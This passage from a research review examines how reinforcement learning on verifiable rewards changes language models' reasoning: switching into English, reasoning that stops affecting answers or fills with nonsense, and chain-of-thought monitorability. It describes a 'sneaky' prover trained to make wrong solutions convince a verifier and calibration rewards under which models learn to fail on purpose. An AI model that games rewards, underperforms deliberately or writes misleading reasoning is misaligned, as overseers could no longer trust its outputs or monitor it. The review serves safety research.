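| Thai | 58% | 6.1% → 16.6% | 37% | 9.4% → 89.9% |
| Ukrainian | 54% | 16.0% → 96.8% | 35% | 0.7% → 0.5% |

Llama was weakest in Korean and Qwen in Ukrainian, but neither model collapsed in its weakest language. Each collapsed in the language where its output already contained the most English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the pattern to how much text in each language the models had learned from, but that doesn't explain why Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. A more likely reason is that training can rarely reward a model for responding in English if it almost never does so. The share of English words only roughly measures how often a model responds in English, since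 it also counts stray labels such as "Step 1".

Two more experiments fit this account. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes unlikely words rarer, kept Llama's reasoning 81% Ukrainian. For Qwen in Korean, adding harder problems cut the Korean share of its reasoning on GSM8K from 94.0% to 14.5% and raised its accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 from 27.1% to 46.7%. On hard problems, a model this small may earn almost no reward unless it reasons in English.

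The collapse is also too large for the single-prompt calculation in the theory section to explain. If 16% of Llama's answers had been in English and had succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 54% for those in Ukrainian, that calculation would cap the English share at 22%. To reach 97%, the same advantage would have to compound over about 13 rounds, with the shift toward English carrying over fully from one set of problems to the next. This is plausible, since training took at least 100 steps to reach that share.

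The choice of starting model mattered more than its size. OLMo2-1B, which was trained almost entirely on English, collapsed in all five languages. The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed in both languages tested, Chinese and Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in the prompt's language and still improved. After the larger OLMo collapsed in Chinese, 95.7% of the Chinese problems it solved were problems it could also solve in English. It seems to have learned to apply its English skills to Chinese questions without getting much better at reasoning in Chinese.

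### The price of staying in Ukrainian

The same team then tried to prevent the collapse in the model's use of Ukrainian. One method, modelled on DeepSeek's reward, added half the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for a correct answer. Another gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 to any answer that was at least half Ukrainian. A third left the reward unchanged but discarded samples that were mostly English, drawing new ones until enough remained.

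All three worked, with between 82% and 88% of words in Ukrainian. Accuracy was 62.5%, 62.1% and 63.8% respectively, compared with 70.9% for the run that collapsed. The models were still more accurate than before training, but they improved only about half as much as the collapsed run.

Other methods led to nearly the same accuracy, so these losses probably didn't come from a flaw in one particular reward. Lowering the temperature gave 65.6%. Two settings that excluded the least likely words during sampling gave 64.2% and 63.5%, and training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together gave 63.5%. Seven settings that had little in common except keeping the model out of English all ended between 62% and 66%. The most natural explanation is that this 3-billion-parameter model is worse at maths in Ukrainian, and that the reward for Ukrainian only stopped it from avoiding that weakness by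 switching to English.

A language reward barely lowers accuracy when the model already stays in the prompt's language. Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't switch away from Korean on Korean GSM8K even without the reward. Adding the reward raised its share of Korean words on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 75.2%. Its accuracy on that test fell from 31.5% to 31.0%, a drop small enough to be noise.

### Stricter rewards and more training

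In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models in the prompt's language without losing accuracy. They trained models on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. If a language detector finds any other language in the reasoning or the answer, the total reward is −1, even if the answer is correct. A wrong answer in the right language gets 0, so switching to English never increases the reward.

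They added a second reward to help the model reason better in its weaker languages. For each problem, they took one of the model's own correct English solutions and asked DeepSeek-V3 what share of its intermediate results also appeared in the new solution. If the new solution's answer was correct, the reward was 1 plus this share, so a Thai solution that reached the same intermediate results as the English one could earn up to 2.

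The baseline, training for correct answers alone, reduced consistency to exactly 0% in all five languages for both the 1.5- and the 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. The table gives averages over those languages on MMATH, a set of 374 problems.

| Training | 1.5B, consistent | 1.5B, accuracy | 7B, consistent | 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond distillation | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
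| Correct answers only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Language penalty | 99.2% | 31.7% | 99.3% | 55.6% |
| Penalty and comparison with English | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| The same, after a second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 98.3% | 63.7% |

The penalty alone lowered accuracy by 18.3 points in the smaller model and 10.4 in the larger one. With the comparison reward and a second round of training, the gaps shrank to 7.3 and 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues stress that the final models were more accurate than their starting models were when free to use any language. But they didn't beat the models trained only for correct answers, which are the right baseline for measuring how much accuracy the constraint takes away. Even this baseline understates the loss, because the correctness-only models never had a second round.

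At 7 billion parameters, the accuracy lost by keeping a model to the prompt's language depended on whether the model had been trained under that constraint. Before any such training, Zhang and colleagues pushed the model towards the prompt's language by starting its reasoning with a restatement of the question. This raised consistency from 8.3% to 44.8% but cut accuracy from 58.6% to 42.5%. After one round of training, the model was more than 99% consistent, with an accuracy of 57.2%. Measurements that force an already trained model to stay in one language, like those by Li and colleagues, may therefore greatly overstate the accuracy that would be lost if the same constraint were applied during training.

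Qwen3-4B-Thinking is an exception. Training it for correct answers alone gave 77.0% accuracy. Restating the question gave 71.4% accuracy and 96.4% consistency, and training with both rewards gave 71.6% accuracy and 99.7% consistency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to translate questions into English and reason there, and that the penalty disrupted this.

### How large a language reward has to be

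Zhang and colleagues also tested a gentler reward, modelled on the one in Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral reasoning models. In their version, a correct answer gets 0.9 and the right language adds 0.1. Switching to English increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points.

For the smaller model, the gap between English and the other languages was about 18 points, and consistency under the gentle reward was 0% in all five languages. For the larger model, the gap was about 10 points, and the reward kept four of the five languages between 90% and nearly 100% consistent, but Korean was at 0%. Before reinforcement learning, only 0.6% of the model's responses to Korean prompts had been consistently in Korean, the lowest share of the five, so there was hardly any Korean reasoning to reward.

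By the same calculation, the bonus of up to 0.5 in the Ukrainian experiment was large enough, because English would have had to succeed 50 percentage points more often to make up for losing it. But size may not be the only thing that matters. When Zhang and colleagues made the gentle reward as large as their own penalty, it still did worse than their full method, although that method also includes the comparison with English.

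Answers can still mix languages when their consistency score is high. When people read 20 answers per language from the final models, across ten languages, they found switches in 29% of the smaller model's answers and 7% of the larger one's. The detector missed many of these. It rated 99.9% of the smaller model's Thai answers as consistent, but people found switches in 55% of the Thai answers they read. A language reward may also fail to carry over to languages outside its training. The 2025 preprint of *Think Natively* reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, was consistent in only about half of its answers across the same ten languages, and in 14% of its Vietnamese answers.

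### Comparing the costs

The table collects the main measurements. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and for training experiments they compare runs with and without the constraint. The last column gives an explanation from the theory section: coupling, too little training, a penalty on something useful, or noise.

| Source | Model and task | Constraint | Consistency | Accuracy | Likeliest explanation |
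|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 in Chinese | Chinese-only decoding | Answers without a switch: 23% → 100% | −5.6 | Loss of useful English terms, or no practice |
| Li and colleagues | Same model, Chinese exam questions | Chinese-only decoding | All Chinese | Higher | No cost |
| Wang and colleagues | Distilled R1 models, Chinese puzzles | Chinese-script decoding | All Chinese script | About 0 | No cost |
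| Wang and colleagues | Same models, Arabic and Hindi puzzles | Native-script decoding | All native script | Lowest of all settings | Coupling, perhaps no practice |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B and Kanana-1.5-8B, maths in Korean | Imitating Korean instead of English reasoning | Not measured | −22.5 and −28.7 | Coupling, perhaps weaker examples |
| DeepSeek | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | Language reward | Steady instead of falling | About 0 | No cost |
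| DeepSeek | Same model, LiveCodeBench | Language reward | Steady instead of falling | Slightly lower | Noise, or a penalty on code terms |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K in Ukrainian | Language reward | 0.3% → 82% of words | −8.4 | Coupling |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge in Korean | Language reward | 72% → 75% of words | −0.5 | Noise |
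| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MMATH | Strict penalty | 0% → 99% of answers | −18.3 | Coupling and too little training |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMATH | Strict penalty | 0% → 99% of answers | −10.4 | Coupling and too little training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same model | Penalty, comparison with English, second round | 0% → 98% of answers | −2.3 | Mostly gone, though the extra round helps |
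| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MMATH | Penalty and comparison with English | 0% → 99.7% of answers | −5.4 | Loss of a learned English routine |

Coupling explains the Ukrainian row best. The loss is several times larger than chance would produce on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and it varies little between methods. The experiment doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because nobody continued the Ukrainian training to see whether the gap would close.

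Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps can narrow a great deal. The models had probably learned to reason mainly in English and could learn to do it in other languages with enough help. If English offered something no other language could replace, a second round of training in Japanese or Thai shouldn't have recovered most of the loss. To confirm this explanation, someone would have to give the correctness-only model the same second round and see whether it pulls ahead again.

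DeepSeek's coding loss is harder to explain. The reward may have counted function names and programming terms as foreign when the prompt was in Chinese. That would explain why performance fell in coding but not in maths, but chance would explain it equally well.

The case that started this research, a model that is fluent in English and Chinese and switches between them, has some of the smallest accuracy losses in the table. The one clear loss, 5.6 points, comes from blocking words in a model that had never been trained without them. A developer who trains an English-Chinese model with a language reward from the start can probably remove most of the mixing with little or no loss of accuracy. For a small model working in Ukrainian or Thai, the developer would probably also have to teach it to reason better in that language.

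## Training experiments on whether reasoning stays readable and useful

A chain of thought in fluent English can still be useless to a reader if it leaves out the steps that matter or has no effect on the answer. Three studies from early 2026 tracked how small models' reasoning changed during reinforcement learning. In one, the reasoning often lost its content. In another, it became more informative, at least at first. In the third, more of it became nonsense while accuracy held up. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies started from different models and measured different things.

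### Reasoning that stops mattering

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures. Causal importance (CIR) is how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. The team cut the reasoning off after k tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had originally given. With all T tokens in place, this probability is p_T. The score is

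CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between two yes-or-no variables with those probabilities. If the answer has a probability of 90% from the first token to the last, the score is 0. If it stays at 10% until the very end and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.53 in bits, out of a maximum of 1.

Sufficiency (SR) measures whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. This can score terse reasoning too low. For example, a reader needs the equation to make use of "Subtract 101, then divide by 91", but a real monitor would normally have it.

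The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. Each measure held steady or rose on its remaining tasks, most reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. But 18 tasks ended with a causal importance below 0.1, and tasks that started low rarely recovered.

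The text was often perfectly grammatical even when scores were low. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model restated the rules, said it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave an answer without deducing any. On another number puzzle, a Llama model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where either score had ended high, the version that reasoned was 18 points ahead. This comparison resembles the forcing test for coupling, except that the model could practise under the constraint. On the low-scoring tasks, reasoning earned no extra reward, so the reward did nothing to keep it informative. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking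 Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models trained on code, maths and logic kept their performance when researchers removed the reasoning afterwards, as Biddulph's account of vestigial reasoning would predict.

Better reasoning could still have helped. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before starting RLVR.

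| Explanations used before RLVR | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% with no explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations. RLVR alone apparently only made the model better at guessing, because the model produced too little useful reasoning to reinforce. On these puzzles, more informative reasoning went along with more reward. But some of the gain may have come simply from o3-mini's explanations showing the model how to solve the puzzles.

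The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to explain the empty reasoning. Yu and colleagues repeated the training on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes the length bias, and the reasoning was equally uninformative.

### Adding usefulness to the reward

Expert explanations aren't always available, so the team also tried adding one of its measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × SR, or reward = correctness + β × CIR.

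With weights of 1, both measures rose whichever one was rewarded, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness alone. Three more runs with a causal-importance reward supported the finding on accuracy, although the correctness-only model learned faster early on. The team couldn't afford repeat runs for sufficiency, which needs a paid grader. To check whether the model was raising its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning, the team removed paraphrases of the question, and the gain remained.

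Yu and colleagues asked a language model whether each piece of reasoning contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and a rich vocabulary. Fine-tuning on o3-mini's explanations improved all three. Models trained with the added rewards did better still on steps and calculations, but their vocabulary was less rich than that of the fine-tuned models. Neither added reward scores vocabulary, so training could still change it while a reward protected another neglected property. Perhaps repetitive, formulaic steps are easier for a grader to follow, though nobody has tested this.

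Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. On a puzzle about rearranging ones and zeros, a model trained with the sufficiency reward counted ten swaps for each of two patterns and concluded that the answer was −1 because the counts were equal. Training on hard competition maths with no added reward raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But in the example the paper prints, the model is asked for the area of a square, describes a triangle with the wrong corners, and still gives the correct area of 4.5.

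Rewards of this kind don't always work. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models that handle images credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it, and the models ended up relying on shortcuts. *FaithRL* (2026), which scored individual steps, did raise the share of steps that a language model judged faithful, from 51.4% to 82.5%. Ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve that share.

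### Reasoning that mentions a hint

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) follow up earlier reports that reasoning becomes more informative during ordinary RLVR. Their main measure uses misleading hints. They add a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (B)" to a question where B is wrong, and see whether the model switches to B. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then reads the output and judges whether the hint influenced the answer.

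The score, called g-mean², multiplies how often this monitor catches real influence by how often it correctly reports none. Suppose a model answers B 60% of the time with the hint and 12% without it. The hint then accounts for 48 of the 60 percentage points, or 80% of the B answers. If the monitor flags 40% of the B answers, its catch rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If it is also right 90% of the time when there is no influence, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

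Xiong and colleagues started from two models that already wrote long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They ran 800 steps of GRPO on different kinds of data, rewarding only task success and correct formatting. The table averages the change in g-mean² over both models on science, code and general knowledge tests.

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
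|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column is somewhat inflated because it uses the best checkpoint, which may have scored high partly by luck. The late column starts from that peak, which makes later progress look worse. But neither bias explains why instruction-following data, which trains a model to meet explicit constraints in the prompt, did so much better than science data. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after other training also raised the peak score, from 0.54 to 0.64 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller model.

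These gains did not depend on the models becoming more capable. When trained only on instruction following, the smaller model got worse at its tasks overall, but its reasoning became easier to monitor.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths had a worse average score with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response (0.29) than with a limit of 4,096 (0.36), although its task performance was slightly better. Problem difficulty had a larger effect. Training on problems that a model solved at most half the time gave an average of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easier ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct answers to hard problems are too rare for training to settle on consistent patterns of reasoning.

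The higher scores may not reflect more honest reasoning. Checkpoints with higher scores gave more attention weight to the prompt, and often gave less to the reasoning when producing the answer. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that comments on everything there will score well even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make models seem more monitorable than they are. As a check, they replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed to match. The results of this test mostly rose and fell with the original scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

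### Nonsense between the useful steps

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026, describes a deliberate attempt to produce strange wording, which neither of the earlier teams was looking for. This team wanted a small model whose reasoning was both illegible and useful, so that researchers could study encoded reasoning directly. They trained R1-distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths and had another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rate the readability of some of the results from 0 to 100.

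Raising the sampling temperature worked best. A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If a sensible token is 1,000 times as likely as a nonsensical one at temperature 1, it is only 100 times as likely at 1.5. There are many thousands of unlikely tokens, so some will turn up in correct answers, and GRPO then rewards them along with the rest of the answer.

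In several GSM8K runs at temperature 1.5, with a small added reward for randomness, nonsense increased while accuracy rose or held steady. In one solution, the model works out that a buyer needs $800 − $240 = $560 for a phone and will earn it in $560 / $80 = 7 weeks. Scraps of computer code and characters from several alphabets appear between these steps, but every step needed for the answer is in plain English. The team found the same pattern in nearly all the examples and concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense. Occasionally an odd token replaced a name or the opening words of a step, but the calculation was still readable.

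Sampling alone can't explain all of the nonsense. After longer training at temperature 1.5 on a larger set of maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote nonsense even at temperature 1, such as "FFFFFF need to find the total number". Certain tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", also recurred in runs with different random seeds, which suggests a cause other than chance.

On GSM8K, removing the added reward for randomness or lowering the temperature to 1.3 left little or no nonsense. Developers could therefore avoid this kind of nonsense by changing a setting, without scoring the reasoning.

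The team also reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from the reference model. The model often solved the problem legibly and then added a long tail of junk, in one case the same two punctuation marks repeated for hundreds of tokens. The junk increased divergence without disrupting the solution, because it came afterward. At a temperature of 0.3, the reasoning often stayed fully legible even after two passes through the data, probably because the model rarely produced odd tokens for training to reinforce.

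None of this proves that the nonsense was useless, since the team mostly relied on reading the outputs. As a better test, the team suggests fine-tuning copies of the original model on the outputs with and without the nonsense and comparing their accuracy. One commenter on the post expects models would eventually start using such text if training went on longer, simply because it is there.

### What length budgets do

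A tight length budget seems a likelier route to a private shorthand, since it rewards a model for packing more into each token. The same project tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with

reward = correctness − 0.002 × |length − budget|.

With a budget of 50 tokens, writing 250 instead lowers the reward by 0.4, so the extra 200 tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training keeps adjusting length.

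After about 30,000 problems, the model mostly filled its 50 tokens with remarks such as "The speed of A and B are known" and then guessed. A gentler version lowered the budget gradually and allowed a margin of 50 tokens either way. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent. The team found no good example of reasoning that was compressed and illegible but still useful.

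Length penalties also lowered accuracy in other experiments. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a length penalty cut a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average response on GSM8K from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that stronger penalties shortened responses faster but also lowered training accuracy faster. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a response below some minimum length can't contain the intermediate steps the answer requires, and the reward becomes effectively random.

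Shorter reasoning doesn't have to be less accurate, though. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute earlier drops in accuracy to poor optimisation. They cut off long responses and changed how training handled the rewards, which shortened outputs by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods. The reasoning models they trained tend to write far more than they need, so a large cut can remove mostly padding, whereas a 50-token budget leaves no room for the calculation.

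Forcing a model to write too much may do more harm to its language. Another commenter had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, a task so hard that its reasoning kept getting shorter. The commenter added a penalty for straying too far from a target length. The model wrote normal text with a target of 600 tokens, strange text at 1,000, and complete gibberish at about 1,600. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. But the result makes sense, because if the extra words don't improve the forecast, the reward doesn't depend on what they are.

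### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting models | Training | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Puzzles, some maths | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether a reader can recover it | Each measure fell on just under half the puzzles for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen |
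| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation | Maths, code, science, instruction following | Whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence | Early gains, then slower gains or a decline |
| *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects* | R1 distillations, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Maths with unusual settings | How readable the wording is | Nonsense around readable steps |

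The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference between the first two studies. Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long reasoning from examples. Most of Yu and colleagues' runs lacked that preparation, and when the team added a little of it, RLVR raised both scores instead of lowering them. Training length is an unlikely explanation, because Yu and colleagues' 20,000 examples per task, in batches of 128, come to about 156 steps, well within the period when Xiong and colleagues saw their largest gains.

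A single text can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. The phone calculation would get a poor grade for readability because it contains scraps of code, but a patient reader could recover the answer. The sudoku text is easy to read but contains no information about how the model chose its numbers. Reasoning that faithfully mentions a hint but has no effect on the model's answer would have a high g-mean² and a low causal importance.

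### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that nonsense can spread through a model's reasoning without lowering accuracy, and that training on a few dozen good examples can keep the reasoning informative. The experiments can't rule out encoded reasoning in large models, because a 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't develop a shorthand over 30,000 problems may lack the ability or the training time. Leading developers train far larger models for far longer.

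*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether larger models depend more on their written reasoning. Models tracked four letters through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from the error. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so 16% to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time. From 4 billion parameters upwards, training after pretraining made almost no difference. So on a task that requires written steps, larger models depended on them more, which is encouraging for monitoring.

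But the tasks that require written steps may change as models grow. With four or more swaps, no model in the study did better than chance without writing out steps. With only two swaps, the success rate of the post-trained Qwen3 models without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. A much larger model may be able to solve a puzzle without the written steps that a small model needs, and its written reasoning on that puzzle could then become as empty as the sudoku text.

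## Experiments that add an ignored property to the training objective

When the reward ignored whether reasoning was informative, the outcome depended on the starting model and the task. Developers who care about such a property can add it to the training objective. Besides language, researchers have tried this with how easily a reader can check a solution, how accurately a model states its confidence, and how much its reasoning reveals about its output. The property usually improved substantially. Models lost between none and about half of the accuracy they would otherwise have gained from training, and much of this loss seems to come from how the training was designed rather than from the property itself.

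### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths without such an objective, rewarding only correct answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Paid checkers then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. The checkers made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of less trained ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. The small KL penalty used in training didn't prevent any of these effects.

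The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Each round begins by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover's prompt then assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier tends to stop falling for the same tricks.

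By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the starting model's, but its accuracy had improved only about half as much as under correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

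The method also depends on the size of the verifier. With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

### Whether legibility has to cost accuracy

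People solve grade-school problems in readable steps, so readable solutions that earn full reward exist. By the free-removal result, asking for them shouldn't lower the best attainable accuracy, at least if the network can represent a policy that writes them. The lower accuracy more likely comes from how the game trains the prover.

Several things may have limited the helpful prover's accuracy. One network played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because training it for the sneaky role pushed the same weights towards wrong answers. The reward also gave −1 to any solution that the verifier rated no better than the group's average, even a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues kept this rule because a version that put correctness first trained less well. Finally, the helpful prover was still becoming more accurate in later rounds,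 so training may have ended too early.

They also suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. To build this, Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for correctness, froze it, and trained a "translator" to restate its solutions so that a small verifier could judge them. They penalized the translator whenever it changed the answer.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in a version of the original game scored 22.3%. The prover's score may exaggerate how much the game lowers accuracy, because the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They ran no test with human readers. They thought the translator's output looked shorter and better structured, but the only result they measured well was that translation barely changed accuracy.

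A translation is also useful for less than the original reasoning would be. It can help someone check whether an answer is right, but it's much less useful for finding out how the solver got there, because the solver's own reasoning can drift as much as before.

### A reward for honest confidence

A correctness reward is 1 for a right answer whether the model claims to be 55% or 99% sure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this reward as "indifferent to the model's confidence". A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

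Training for correctness alone can make a model's stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, and its score on this measure fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank over the same training, from 0.435 to 0.372, probably because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed very high.

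Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and use

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. It looks as though it might tempt a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong, since a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero incurs no penalty. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

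p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

If the added term has too much weight, a model can do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When k multiplies the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would do better to fail on purpose at those questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that the Brier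 term avoids this problem only when k is at most 1. They report that models trained with badly designed rewards do learn to fail selectively on practical datasets. The logarithmic score, another common choice, has the same flaw at its ordinary weight. At even odds, an honest model gains 0.5 on average for correctness and loses 0.69 for uncertainty.

The free-removal result holds for a penalty of any size because it assumes that some output earns the top reward with no penalty. No such output exists when a model is unsure of the answer, because even a perfectly honest output has an expected penalty of kp(1 − p).

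### What calibration costs

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty, once on maths and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
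|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Maths, supervised start and Brier term | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The model with the Brier term lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in the subject it trained on. The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues merely prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.34.

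Ma and colleagues found larger losses when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 and from 32.0% to 26.7% on a version of LiveCodeBench. The AIME drop is weak evidence of a loss in maths, because it amounts to about two of the test's 30 problems. The model with the Brier term did better than the correctness-only model on three other maths tests, and the average over all five fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%. The evidence of a loss in coding is stronger, since accuracy fell on all three coding tests.

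Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is more confident when it is right, training it to answer correctly more often also raises its confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. A simpler problem is that GRPO gives the whole output the same credit, so a badly chosen confidence number at the end also counts against the reasoning before it.

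Their remedy credits the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for matching a target. That target blends the answer's own result with the success rate of its whole group, which is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty. Average maths accuracy was 60.8% with a calibration error of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward. On the LiveCodeBench version above, accuracy recovered to 31.4%. So the two goals can conflict during training without much loss of accuracy or calibration in the finished model. *RL-ARC* (2026) addresses the same problem, also using confidence stated during the reasoning, and claims better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

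### A reward for informative reasoning

A stated confidence only helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. Someone reading a chain of thought may want to know many other things about what the model will do, and a developer can't list them all in advance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore reward reasoning for being informative about the output in general.

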